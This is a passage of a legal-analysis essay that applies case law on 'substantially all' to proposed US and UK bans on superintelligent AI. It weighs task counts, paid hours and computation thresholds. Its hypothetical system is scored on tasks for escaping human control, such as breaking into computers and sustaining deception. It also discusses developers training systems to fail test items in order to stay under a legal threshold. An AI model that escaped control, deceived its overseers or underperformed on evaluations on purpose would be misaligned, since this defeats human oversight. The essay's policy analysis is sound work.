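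A knowledge requirement helps even less when experts disagree. In its brief supporting McFadden, *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that courts use conflicting tests of similarity and that scientists have no agreed method. According to the Congressional Research Service, one court had already found the drug law vague as applied to defendants in a case where scientific witnesses disagreed about the substance. Accountants could likewise disagree about a company, as the two sides in the City Investing case did about which measure of income to use.

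### The rule of lenity

Under the old rule of lenity, a judge must choose the reading that favours the defendant if a criminal statute is still ambiguous after the judge has finished interpreting it. Middle Tennessee State University recounts an example from the English jurist Blackstone, in which a man who had stolen only one horse escaped punishment under a law against "stealing horses".

Lenity rarely decides a case, because judges turn to it last. They first consider the wording, the rest of the statute, earlier decisions and the legislature's purpose, and by then they have usually settled on a meaning. In his pension opinion, Easterbrook concluded that "substantially all" already had an established meaning. A judge who used his method in a criminal case would therefore find no ambiguity for lenity to resolve.

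The rule also fits some parts of the phrase better than others. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, a law review article, distinguishes ambiguous statutes, which have a small number of possible meanings, from vague ones, which have no settled meaning. The choice of base is often ambiguous. In the factory example, the firm sold 60% of its gross assets but all of its operating assets. A judge who could not otherwise choose between those bases would have to use gross assets, and the seller would probably avoid conviction.

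The threshold does not have a short list of possible meanings. If 85% and 95% are both reasonable readings, lenity favours 95%, because fewer sales would then be crimes. But the same argument would favour 97% over 95%, and so on, until a seller could avoid liability by keeping one delivery van. Lenity can therefore push a near-universal phrase towards the top of its range, but judges would have to stop at the highest figure that still distinguishes "substantially all" from "all".

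Lenity would instead favour a low threshold if reaching it kept someone out of prison. Suppose a law makes it a crime to withhold records unless a company has already handed over "substantially all" of them. Under that law, a higher threshold would make more people guilty.

Lenity can also matter outside criminal courts. In his separate opinion in *Johnson*, Thomas defined penal laws to include those that impose fines through civil proceedings, but not those that only create a duty to pay tax. Under that definition, lenity could help a company facing a heavy civil fine, though it would not have helped the Smotherses, who were disputing how much tax they owed.

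### When the share becomes clear only afterwards

The hardest case is a defendant who could not have known the relevant percentage when she acted. Suppose a law makes it a crime for a company to sell substantially all of its assets without warning its pension fund. In March the company's director sells its factory for $80 million and keeps patents that its accountants value at $40 million, so she believes she has sold two-thirds of the assets. In November a court invalidates most of the patents, and the rest are worth $5 million, which would mean she sold 94% of the assets.

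Prosecutors would rely on *Nash v. United States*, a 1913 antitrust case in which the Supreme Court said the law is full of instances where a person's fate depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree. Scalia quoted that line with approval in *Johnson*. The director chose to sell a large share of the company and could have left a wider margin or warned the fund. The Court has also said that it is not unfair to make people who deliberately go close to a line take the risk of crossing it. If uncertainty were always an excuse, companies would have a reason to avoid careful valuations.

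The director's lawyers would answer that fair notice depends on what she could have known in March, and that however careful she was, she could not have known then how the court would rule in November. They could cite *International Harvester v. Kentucky*, a 1914 decision that Scalia also quoted, for the point that people can predict how a rule applies to actual facts much better than to imaginary ones. A law that punished wrong forecasts would also discourage lawful sales, because careful directors would stay far below the threshold. And prosecutors could wait to see which sales turned out badly before deciding whom to charge, which is the kind of arbitrary enforcement the vagueness doctrine is meant to prevent.

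The director has the better argument if the law uses the November value. *Nash* is about judging a situation that already exists, and in March the patents had a market price. If the law uses the March value, the case is an ordinary dispute about evidence, and the prosecution's argument is much stronger. The patents may have been overvalued even then, and a buyer's offer or an internal memo could show it.

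A knowledge requirement would resolve most of these cases sensibly. The director would be innocent if she honestly believed the patents were worth $40 million, and guilty if she knew they were nearly worthless and that the sale therefore covered substantially all the assets. The requirement would also work for sales in stages, since whoever makes the last sale can add up the earlier ones.

But it would do little for a director who knows the exact share and is unsure only about the threshold. Her safest course is to stay below every figure that a court has accepted, and the lowest in Delaware is the 51% in *Katz*. A prison penalty would therefore deter directors from selling even half of a company. This is the strongest reason for a criminal court to reject *Katz* and require something close to Strine's "essentially everything".

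## How would a court read a ban on AI that outperforms humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks"?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a federal bill that would ban superintelligence and send some violators to prison for up to 20 years. AI developers subject to such a law would want to know how many tasks a system can do better than people before it becomes illegal. No court has interpreted a ban on superintelligence, so any prediction has to rely on decisions about other things, such as company assets, pension contributions and product labels.

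### The Statement and the two bills

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Statement is a public call, not a draft law, but a March 2026 draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes its demand for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

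The two bills that define superintelligence use weaker wording. The first is S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It defines a superintelligence as AI that has, or can easily be modified to have, three characteristics: it can work on its own for long stretches towards broad goals, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it may be able to change itself in ways that could get around human control.

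S. 2938 would not ban anything that meets this definition. It would make the developers of the largest AI systems join a government testing programme, fine those that refused at least $1 million a day, and have the Department of Energy propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would be an actual prohibition. According to their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would cover AI systems that "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". S. 2938 uses nearly the same wording, but with "most" instead of "a broad range of". The sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it on September 3 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

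The text they released three weeks later seems to use "most" again. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks". That is a journalist's paraphrase, and other journalists left the amount out. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote only of a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Without the bill's exact words, which a court would need, "most" is likely but not certain. An alternative definition in the bill covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

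| Text | Share of tasks | Comparison with people | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | "significantly outperform all humans" | None |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | "most domains or tasks" | "match or exceed" | Testing and reports, if enacted |
| Sanders and Casar's early summary, September 2026 | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "match or exceed" | Described a planned ban |
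| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | "most domains or tasks", as reported | "beats" or "exceeds", as reported | Ban with prison terms, if enacted |

The ban is not law. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on September 23 that the bill did not yet have a number, and Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Congress does not appear to have acted on it since. The early summary compared the bill's 20-year maximum penalty to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and also listed a "corporate death penalty."

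### A system that wins 176 of 200 tasks

Suppose Congress enacted a ban in the Statement's words, and a court accepted a list of 200 cognitive tasks in ten groups of 20. A developer's system beats the best person at 176 of the tasks, or 88%. It fails all 20 tasks in the group that covers face-to-face care and teaching, where it cannot calm a frightened patient or keep a class of six-year-olds interested as well as a skilled person can. It also fails four tasks in other groups.

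The system looks weaker if the court weights each task by the paid hours people spend on it. The care and teaching group takes up 25% of those hours and the other four failures take up 3%, so the system wins tasks that make up only 72% of the hours. It looks stronger if the court counts only the 80 tasks that bear on escaping human control, such as breaking into computers. The system wins 79 of those, or about 99%, and fails only at keeping a deception consistent for several weeks.

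If the threshold is the 90% that the IRS asks for in takeovers, the ban covers the system when only the control tasks count, but not when the share is measured by number of tasks or by hours. If the threshold is the 85% from the pension case or the 80% from the research credit, the ban also covers the system by number of tasks. If it is the two-thirds from the mental health rules, the ban covers the system by all three measures.

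The choice between 85% and 90% therefore matters only if a court counts every task equally, and even then the evidence may matter more. A threshold of 85% requires 170 wins, so the prosecution would fail if the jury had a reasonable doubt about seven of the 176.

The jury would also have to know what counts as a win, which depends on the statute's wording. Suppose that 20 of the 176 wins are narrow, and that the system ties with the best person on six of the tasks it did not win. If the statute said "significantly outperform", the narrow wins might not count, which would leave 156 tasks, or 78%, below the 80% threshold. If it said "match or exceed", the ties would count too, which would make 182 tasks, or 91%, above the 90% threshold.

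### What the system cannot do

The FTC allows only "negligible" foreign content under "all or virtually all". Twenty-four tasks out of 200 are not negligible, and neither is 28% of paid hours. One control task out of 80 is probably negligible, unless it is the most important one. The FTC would not ignore a cheap foreign movement in an American watch, because the watch needs the movement to keep time. Sustaining a deception could be similarly important, because a system that cannot do it may be caught by the people questioning it before it can use its other skills.

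The developer would benefit from a rule that some governments wanted for trade agreements, under which countries could not leave out any major sector. Here, the system does not outperform humans on an entire group of tasks, which accounts for a tenth of the tasks and a quarter of the paid hours. Under this rule, the ban would not cover the system even if it outperformed humans on all of the other 180 tasks. But the argument fails if only control tasks count, since none of them are in that group.

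A prosecutor could try to remove the missing group from the base by arguing that comforting a patient is an emotional skill, not one of the "cognitive" tasks the Statement refers to. Without that group, the system wins 176 of 180 tasks, or 98%, and 96% of the remaining paid hours, so it would pass every percentage threshold on both measures. The developer could answer that working out what a frightened person needs to hear takes a great deal of thought. That answer seems right, but the dispute over "cognitive" could decide the case without anyone disputing what "essentially all" means.

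Delaware cases on whether a company has sold substantially all of its assets depend largely on whether it keeps a viable business. The closest equivalent for AI is what people can still do better than the system. People would keep more than a quarter of paid work, including most of nursing and primary teaching, and a company that kept a healthy business of that size would have a good argument that it had not sold substantially all of its assets. But a judge who thought the law was about control would ask whether people could still restrain the system, which might depend entirely on whether they could catch it lying.

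### Counting only the tasks that matter for control

Judges in the tax cases decided which assets to count based on the law's purpose. In *Smothers* the court counted only the assets the business needed to operate, so transferring 15% of the company's net worth qualified as "substantially all". A judge could read a superintelligence ban the same way. If the ban exists to keep people in control of AI, the judge would count only the tasks a system needs to escape human control, and a system that outperforms humans at 79 out of 80 of those tasks would meet the "essentially all" threshold.

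There is some evidence for that purpose. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the aim as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control". The Statement's condition that superintelligence be built "controllably" suggests the same purpose. A court might give a press release little weight, but this one at least came before the bill, unlike the senator's late explanation in the pension case.

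The structure of the two bills counts against this reading, because courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant. S. 2938 treats the ability to get around human control as a separate characteristic. If "most domains or tasks" also included tasks related to control, the two criteria would largely overlap. The same reading would create a similar overlap in the Sanders-Casar bill, because its alternative definition already covers systems that could disempower humanity.

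If a law used only the Statement's phrase, a judge would be freer to count only the control tasks, because no second definition would conflict with that reading. The judge would still have to explain why "cognitive tasks" means fewer than half of the cognitive tasks on the list. Judge Garza's objection in *Smothers* applies here, since Congress could have written the narrower phrase if it had wanted it. The British private member's bill described in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* does something similar by covering systems able to neutralise or subvert human authorities, whatever share of tasks they can do.

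The table applies each method to the hypothetical system, with the care and teaching group included in the list. The last column shows the base a judge might choose to fit the law's purpose.

| Method | All tasks, counted equally (88%) | All tasks, weighted by paid hours (72%) | Only tasks that bear on control (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| 85% | Covered | Outside | Covered |
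| 80% | Covered | Outside | Covered |
| Two-thirds | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "Virtually all", with a negligible remainder | Outside | Outside | Probably covered |
| No major sector missing | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Delaware's question about what remains | Probably outside | Outside | Probably covered |

These results are inferences, because the percentages come from laws about other subjects and a judge in an AI case would not have to follow any of them.

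### Is a task like an asset?

The most serious objection to using these cases is that assets have a common unit, money, and tasks do not. A company that divides a $60 million factory into two plants still has $60 million of factory, but the share of tasks a system wins depends on how the list divides them. With the same abilities, the system would have won 176 of 220 tasks, or 80%, if the care and teaching group had been split into 40 narrower tasks, and 176 of 190, or about 93%, if the group had been merged into ten broader ones.

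Whoever writes the list of tasks can therefore produce almost any result near the threshold without being dishonest. An agency that wanted the ban to cover more systems could split programming into fifty tasks, and a developer that wanted it to cover fewer could do the same with nursing.

Weighting tasks by paid hours would supply a unit and reduce this problem, because splitting a task also splits its hours. But it would also make a system look less capable as it took over more work. Suppose people work 100 hours, 72 of them on tasks the system does better, and employers then give the system half of those 72 hours. People are left with 36 hours on tasks the system does better and 28 on the other tasks, so the system's share falls from 72% to about 56%. Trade negotiators had the same difficulty with tariffs, which reduce the trade that the percentage is supposed to measure. A statute could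 avoid this by fixing the hours at a date before the system went on sale, much as the judge in the UV bond case went back to the day the shareholders approved the plan. Paid hours would still be a poor measure of danger, because a dangerous ability, such as breaking out of a secure computer, may account for very few of them.

A second difference is that a sale takes the factory away from the seller, while a system that outperforms people at a task takes nothing from them directly. A surgeon can still operate after a machine can do it better. Delaware's question about what remains makes sense for AI only if "what remains" means something like "the tasks people still do best", which may have little to do with whether people are safe.

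The cases are more useful than these differences suggest, because courts have had to apply such phrases to things without a reliable price. Judge Wisdom counted a uniform company's reputation and sales staff, and trade officials considered counting customs categories. The research credit lets a company measure its activities by cost or on another reasonable basis. These methods all had faults, but people used or seriously considered them.

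Judges also borrow from other fields of law. The Delaware court in *Winston* used decisions on shareholder votes to interpret a contract about preferred shares, and Easterbrook used tax regulations to interpret pension law. A judge applying "essentially all" to AI would look for the nearest authority, and would probably start with the decisions on "substantially all".

On balance, a court could apply the older cases' method to tasks, but not their numbers. It would have to choose a base, a measure and a threshold, just as it does for assets, and the older cases show what goes wrong when it chooses badly. The 85% in the pension case was a share of money. Applying it to a count of tasks would imply a precision that a list of 200 arbitrary items does not have.

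### Holding a skill back

A developer could try to stay outside the ban by leaving out a skill, as a company might keep one delivery van. Suppose the system is bad at care and teaching only because the developer chose not to train it for them. If a week of extra training would let it outperform humans on 16 of those 20 tasks, its total would be 192 of 200, or 96%.

The Statement's wording does not address a system that would gain the banned abilities after a week's training. A prosecutor would have to argue that the system "can" already do what it could do after that training, which stretches the word. S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar summary both expressly include AI that someone can easily modify to have those abilities. That closes an obvious gap, but it makes the jury judge a system that nobody has built. The developer could then raise Justice Scalia's objection to imagined burglaries, an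 argument it would not have under the Statement's wording.

The developer could also split the system into two models, one that wins 90 of the tasks and another that wins the remaining 86. Separately they would win 45% and 43%, so neither would meet even "most", but sold together in one product they would win 88%.

The bond cases suggest that a court would ask whether the two models were parts of one plan, and a product that passes each request to the better model would be strong evidence that they were. The answer could also depend on the statute's definitions. S. 2938 defines an "AI system" as a particular model, program or tool, which would favour treating the models separately. But its definition of superintelligence refers to "artificial intelligence", which the bill defines more loosely as technology that enables a device or software to do certain things. Two models working together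 could fit that description. The Sanders-Casar summary refers to "an artificial intelligence system", which makes it slightly easier for the developer to argue that the models should be treated separately.

### Protection or leniency?

The purpose of a ban favours a broad reading. If its supporters are right about the danger, a system that escapes human control could do irreparable harm, and it might be able to escape long before it outperformed humans at every cognitive task, such as teaching six-year-olds. A judge who waited for a system to master the last few percent of tasks would defeat the law's purpose. The harm from an escape would outweigh the profit a developer loses by having to stop at 80% of tasks and the better product the public loses.

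As Easterbrook reasoned in the pension case, naming a goal does not show how far Congress meant to pursue it. The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill also have more than one goal. According to Roll Call, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs they might bring. Legislators who wanted to stop AI well short of human ability at everything had many weaker phrases available. If they chose "essentially all", the natural inference is that they meant to ban only systems with almost no gaps.

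A prison penalty strengthens the narrow reading. If a judge still could not choose between counting tasks and counting paid hours after considering everything else, the rule of lenity would favour hours, because counting hours gives 72% rather than 88%, and the lower figure helps the developer. Lenity would also favour a high threshold. It would not help the developer if the judge had already concluded from the text and purpose that only control tasks count.

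The narrow reading could also limit the statute's other provisions. Under the Sanders-Casar summary, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A judge who read "essentially all" strictly to protect a defendant from prison would probably give it the same meaning there, so fewer systems would be subject to destruction. A legislature that adds severe criminal penalties to show that it takes the danger seriously could end up with a ban that covers fewer systems.

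The narrow reading is better for a criminal law that uses the Statement's wording, because it fits the text and gives developers fairer warning. The argument for a broad reading is much stronger if the law only lets an agency order a developer to stop and test a system. A mistake would then delay the developer and cost it money, but nobody would go to prison.

### "Most" and "a broad range" are easier to satisfy

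In ordinary English, "most" means more than half, so a bare majority is enough, though Judge Flaum thought it plainly too little for "substantially all". The invented system passes that threshold whether one counts tasks, paid hours or control tasks, so the disputes about 80%, 85% and 90% would disappear.

S. 2938 supports reading phrases like "virtually all" differently from "most". Its opening statement of Congress's views mentions AI approaching human-level ability "in virtually all domains", while its definition uses "most domains or tasks". Courts presume that such a change in wording is deliberate, but the presumption is a little weaker than usual here because the opening statement has no legal effect of its own and describes where AI is heading.

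Even with "most", parties could still argue about what to count. The phrase covers "domains or tasks", and the ten groups could be the domains. The system wins a majority of the tasks in nine of them. But if winning a domain meant winning every task in it, the four scattered failures could rule out up to four more domains, leaving five of ten, which is not most. The word "or" probably prevents that result, because the system wins 176 of the 200 tasks, which is most of them however the domains are counted.

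S. 2938 also has its own version of the major-sector rule, because the tasks must include some "related to decisionmaking, learning, and adaptive behaviors". A system that could not learn anything new might therefore fall outside the definition even if it beat humans at 90% of the tasks on the list. The developer in the example might argue that teaching children is "related to" learning, but the bill almost certainly refers to the system's own learning. The developer would have a better defence under the other two parts of the definition, because a system could beat humans at 88% of the tasks and still be unable to work alone for long or to change itself.

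The early summary of the Sanders-Casar bill uses the phrase "a broad range", which does not require any particular share of tasks. A system that matched people at only 60 of the 200 tasks (30%), spread over six groups, might still qualify. AI products already on the market could also be covered. That result would be hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill leaves other AI alone, so a judge would have good reason to demand more than the words seem to require. No one can say how much more, because the phrase does not name an amount, such as "all" or "half", that a judge could start from.

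If the final text uses "most", the defence might argue that the sponsors dropped the looser phrase, "a broad range", because they wanted a stricter test. That argument would be stronger if the phrase had appeared in an earlier version of the bill, but it appeared in a one-page summary, whose writer may have been paraphrasing.

### Which answers hold under every method?

The invented system would meet the "most domains or tasks" requirement by any reasonable count, which is the firmest conclusion here. The wording reported for the Sanders-Casar bill therefore poses a greater legal risk to a developer than the Statement's wording, although the two sound similar in public debate.

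Whether this system meets "essentially all" depends more on what a court counts than on the threshold it sets. If only control tasks count, the system meets every threshold from two-thirds to 90%. If paid hours count, it meets only the two-thirds threshold, which a court is least likely to accept for "essentially all". The threshold decides the case only if every task counts equally.

Some other systems would be easier to classify. A system that outperformed humans on 99% of the tasks, however the tasks are counted, would be covered under any of these methods if it had no group of tasks missing and no crucial weakness. At 60% on every count, a system would fall outside all of them, and the only support for covering it would be the 51% in *Katz*, which a criminal court has strong reasons not to follow.

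The developer of the system in between would most likely be acquitted under a criminal ban that used the Statement's words. The system fails an entire group of tasks that make up a quarter of people's paid hours, and few people would describe what it can do as "essentially all cognitive tasks". This prediction assumes that the judge accepts care and teaching as cognitive and does not limit the list to tasks that bear on control. If either assumption is wrong, the developer would probably lose.

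## What wording would leave less for the courts to decide?

Most of the doubt about the system that wins 176 of 200 tasks comes from the phrase "essentially all", and a legislature could choose different wording. State legislatures have already tried to fix "substantially all" in company law, and some ended the disputes by giving up most of the protection the phrase provided.

### Asking what the company keeps

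Under the Model Business Corporation Act, the template for state company laws, whether shareholders must approve a sale depends on what the company has left afterwards. Mississippi's version requires their approval only if the sale would leave the company "without a significant continuing business activity". *Rules, Standards, and the Model Business Corporation Act* (Dooley, 2011) describes the safe harbour, under which a company needs no vote if the business it keeps accounted for at least 25% of total assets in the last fiscal year, and at least 25% of either pre-tax income or revenue.

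Suppose a company owns hotels and laundries, with $200 million of assets, $100 million of revenue and $20 million of pre-tax income. It sells the hotels and keeps the laundries, which have $60 million of assets, $20 million of revenue and $6 million of income. Because the laundries make up 30% of assets and 30% of income, the board can sell the other 70% of the company's assets without a vote. The laundries' share of revenue is only 20%, but their share of income is enough. If their income had been $4 million, the sale would have fallen outside the safe harbour, and a court would have to decide whether the laundries were "significant".

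Dooley, a law professor who served as the Act's reporter, thought a rule was clearly better than a standard here. He objected that asking about a company's "purpose", as Delaware does, encourages judges to second-guess its plans. In *Katz*, the judge gave weight to the planned switch from steel drums to plastic ones, which Dooley considered a normal board decision.

The Model Act would probably have changed the result in *Katz*. The drum maker was keeping 49% of its assets and about 55% of its sales, well inside the safe harbour. But the operations it kept were losing money, which was the best reason for giving shareholders a vote. Because revenue can satisfy the safe harbour's second condition, a board can sell the profitable half of a company without a shareholder vote.

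The Act also leaves some questions to judges. A company that sells 90% of its assets and keeps a small, profitable business is outside the safe harbour, and the wording doesn't settle whether the remaining 10% can be "significant". Even so, 33 jurisdictions have adopted "all or substantially all" of the Act, according to the American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020).

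### Texas, Nevada and Delaware

Texas kept the phrase "all or substantially all" and defined it. According to FindLaw's *Texas Business Organizations Code*, the term excludes a transaction if the company continues "to engage in one or more businesses" afterward, or if it puts "a portion" of the proceeds into a business it then runs. Neither exclusion has a minimum size, so under a literal reading a company could sell everything for $100 million, put $1 million into a coffee shop and skip the shareholder vote.

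In a 2004 case in the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, Justice Frost wrote that an earlier version of this definition effectively removed the need for shareholder approval in many extraordinary deals. Texas courts have little to decide about how much a company must keep, but only because keeping almost anything is enough to avoid the approval requirement.

Nevada requires a vote only when an ordinary corporation sells "all" of its assets. *Corporate M and A 2026*, by four Nevada lawyers (Cunningham, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026), points out that a company could read this to mean that keeping any asset, however insignificant, avoids the vote. No Nevada court has ruled on the point. The lawyers advise companies to hold a vote anyway if they are selling substantially all of their assets, so even "all" has not given their clients certainty.

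The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 126* (2023) would have added "or substantially all". A committee proposed striking that phrase in *Assembly Amendment No. 323 to Assembly Bill No. 126* (2023), and Nevada's code, as revised in April 2026, still has only "all". A company could argue that lawmakers considered the broader phrase and rejected it. A shareholder could answer that the bill's title called the change a clarification, which suggests that its sponsors thought "all" already had the broader meaning. Fenwick's *Nevada Adopts Significant Amendments to its Corporate Law* (2025) lists no change to the rules on asset sales among the state's 2025 reforms.

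Delaware's own amendments are narrower. One counts subsidiaries' assets, which settles part of the base against which a sale is measured, and the other exempts sales by secured lenders. Neither changes the threshold, so a lawyer advising on any other sale still has to work from *Gimbel*, *Katz* and *Hollinger*.

### Six ways to write an AI ban

The AI bills use some of these techniques and add others. The most detailed is a British bill that the nonprofit ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. It is unlikely to become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from a few months earlier, is still a useful collection of drafting ideas.

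The table applies six kinds of wording to the invented system, which wins 88% of the tasks by number, 72% by paid hours, and all but one of the 80 control tasks.

| Technique | Sample wording | Result for the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Defined percentage | "outperforms the best human at 90% or more of the 200 tasks in the schedule, each counted once" | Not covered |
| Safe harbour | "not a superintelligence if it fails to outperform humans at 25% of the listed tasks and at tasks taking up 25% of paid hours" | Not protected, so a court decides |
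| Presumption | "presumed to be a superintelligence if it outperforms humans at 80% of the listed tasks, unless the developer shows that humans can reliably control it" | Covered unless the developer proves otherwise |
| Delegation | "meets the criteria that the department sets by regulation" | Unknown until the department acts |
| Computation | "trained on 10^25 or more operations" | Depends on how the developer trained it |
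| Dangerous ability | "able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity" | Depends on how much the failed task matters |

### A percentage with a list

Nevada law offers a model for defining such a term as a percentage. The state's rural electric cooperatives need their members' consent to sell a "substantial portion" of their assets, which Public.Law's *NRS 81.505* defines as 25% or more of total book value. The definition specifies the threshold (25%), the base (total assets) and the measure (book value).

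The AI version in the table does the same. A prosecutor could not ask the court to count only control tasks, and a developer could not ask it to count paid hours. The developer would know that its system becomes illegal at 180 wins.

But the legislature would still have to define a win. Suppose that, on ten of the 24 tasks it fails, the system beats the best person in one attempt out of three. If the testers allow five attempts and count the best one, the system should win about nine of those ten. Its total would rise from 176 to about 185, or 92%, and the system would become illegal without having changed. The definition would also have to cover who the best person is, which tools the system may use and how long it may take.

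A developer that knows the threshold could easily stay below it by halting training at 179 wins or training the system to do badly on a few listed tasks. ControlAI's draft partly addresses cheating on tests. Government inspectors could test a system without the developer watching, the developer could not keep the detailed results, and ministers could publish only conclusions too general to reveal the method. This secrecy would make it harder to train a system to fail particular test questions. It would also prevent an honest developer from checking its own score in advance, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that the percentage removed.

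### Safe harbours and presumptions

A safe harbour settles the easy cases and leaves the hard ones for the courts. The sample wording takes its 25% figure from the Model Act. The invented system falls short at 12% of the tasks and 28% of the paid hours, so it does not meet the first condition. Makers of translation software or chess programs would know they were protected, which may be the most valuable thing the statute could give them.

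The Model Act's safe harbour has a serious flaw when the danger is loss of control. A developer could qualify by leaving 50 tasks untrained, all in nursing, teaching and similar work that takes up many paid hours, even if its system became expert at breaking into computers. A better safe harbour would require independent testers to find that the system lacks dangerous skills, and would give no credit for weakness at harmless tasks.

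A presumption decides who loses when there is little evidence, as the burden of proof did in the shipyard's case. Developers know far more about their systems than the government does, so it is reasonable to make them produce the evidence. One form of the main offence in ControlAI's draft is recklessness, which requires a "substantial risk" that the work could lead to superintelligence. A court would presume that risk once the work had produced a "material improvement" in certain dangerous skills.

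A presumption can also protect people who follow a procedure. According to Fenwick, under Nevada's 2025 reforms a controlling shareholder is presumed not to have breached a duty if a committee of disinterested directors approved the deal. An AI statute could likewise presume that a system is lawful if approved testers have cleared it. Developers would then look for friendly testers, so the statute would need to define independence strictly.

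Presumptions against the developer are better suited to civil orders than to prison sentences. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime, so a law that made the defendant disprove one would probably be unconstitutional. ControlAI's draft has a milder rule that might be constitutional. It would let officials set test scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, "but not conclusive evidence".

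### Letting someone else decide

A statute can also leave less to the courts by naming who decides whether its standard is met. Delaware lets a board approve documents in "substantially final" form. Since 2025, Nevada has let directors approve any preliminary form they "deem appropriate in their business judgment". *Nevada Bill Would Expressly Allow Directors To Approve Documents In "Preliminary Form"*, a post on a corporate law blog, argues that Delaware's wording "invites litigation over the meaning of 'substantially'". Nevada's wording avoids that dispute by leaving the decision to the directors. A superintelligence ban could not work that way, because each developer would be judging its own system.

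The statute could instead delegate the definition to an agency. An agency can test systems, hear from experts and revise a threshold every year, none of which a court can do well. Since *Loper Bright*, the delegation is safest if the statute names the phrase that the agency may define.

Delegation leaves everything open until the agency acts, and someone usually gains from delay. If the ban takes effect only once the rules exist, developers have a reason to lobby against the rules and to release systems early. The Sanders-Casar bill would reverse that incentive by pausing advanced AI at once. According to Stan, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could leave a few posts empty.

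ControlAI's draft puts more limits on the officials. Before making rules on dangerous skills, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a written assessment that links each precaution to a specific threat and gives evidence that the precautions restrict no more than those threats require. The Home Secretary would have to review the assessment at least every six months, and adding a new skill to the list would need Parliament's approval. These duties would give a court something definite to check, though not a number.

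### Counting computation

Computation is easier to measure than ability. Training an AI system takes many arithmetic operations, and developers can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they run. Stan reports that the Sanders-Casar bill's summary defines a system as "advanced" if its training took 10^25 or more operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, sets the threshold for the government testing programme at 10^26.

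The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is larger than it looks. A developer with 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^25 in 29 days, but would need more than nine months to reach 10^26.

A computing threshold avoids arguments about nursing, tasks and wins. It also applies before the system exists, and a developer can work out in advance whether a training run will cross it. Neither bill uses the threshold to define superintelligence, which is sensible because a large training run might produce a system that only makes videos, and a smaller one might produce something more dangerous.

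The line also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halves each year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and fall below even the lower line in four. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would have the Department of Energy propose ways for regulation to keep up with "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency".

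Developers could also divide the work to stay below the limit. Two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations would both be below the Sanders-Casar line, even if the developer sold them as one product. A developer might also train one model, use it to write training data for a second, and count only the second. The statute would need a rule for adding up linked steps, like the "series of transactions" clause in Liberty Media's bonds, and courts would then have to decide which steps belonged to one plan. Computation that a system uses after training, to work longer on a hard problem, would not count unless the statute included it.

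### Defining the danger

The last option is to drop the share of tasks from the definition. ControlAI's draft covers a system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The Sanders-Casar bill's alternative definition, which concerns destroying or disempowering humanity, also sets no share. Sanders and Casar's early summary mentioned only disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

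This wording fits the purpose of a ban much better than "essentially all cognitive tasks" does. Whether the system can comfort a patient doesn't matter, and a developer gains nothing by leaving out a harmless skill. The judge also doesn't have to narrow the list of tasks to make the law work, whereas Judge Wisdom had to narrow the list of assets in *Smothers*.

This wording still leaves questions of degree, because someone has to decide what damage is "serious" and what counts as "undermining" a government. The two definitions also set very different thresholds. A system that could shut down police communications across Britain for a week might well meet ControlAI's definition, but it would be nowhere near disempowering humanity. ControlAI's earlier proposal, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and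 upend international stability". The "and" would exclude a system with only two of those abilities, and the later draft uses "or" instead.

Proof is the larger problem, because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government. A jury would have to predict what the system could do. For the invented system, the prosecution would point to the 79 control tasks it wins. Defence experts would testify that a system that cannot keep up a deception for several weeks would be caught before it got far. The jury's prediction would be uncomfortably close to the imagined burglaries in *Johnson*, although in an actual case the system would be real and experts could test its separate skills.

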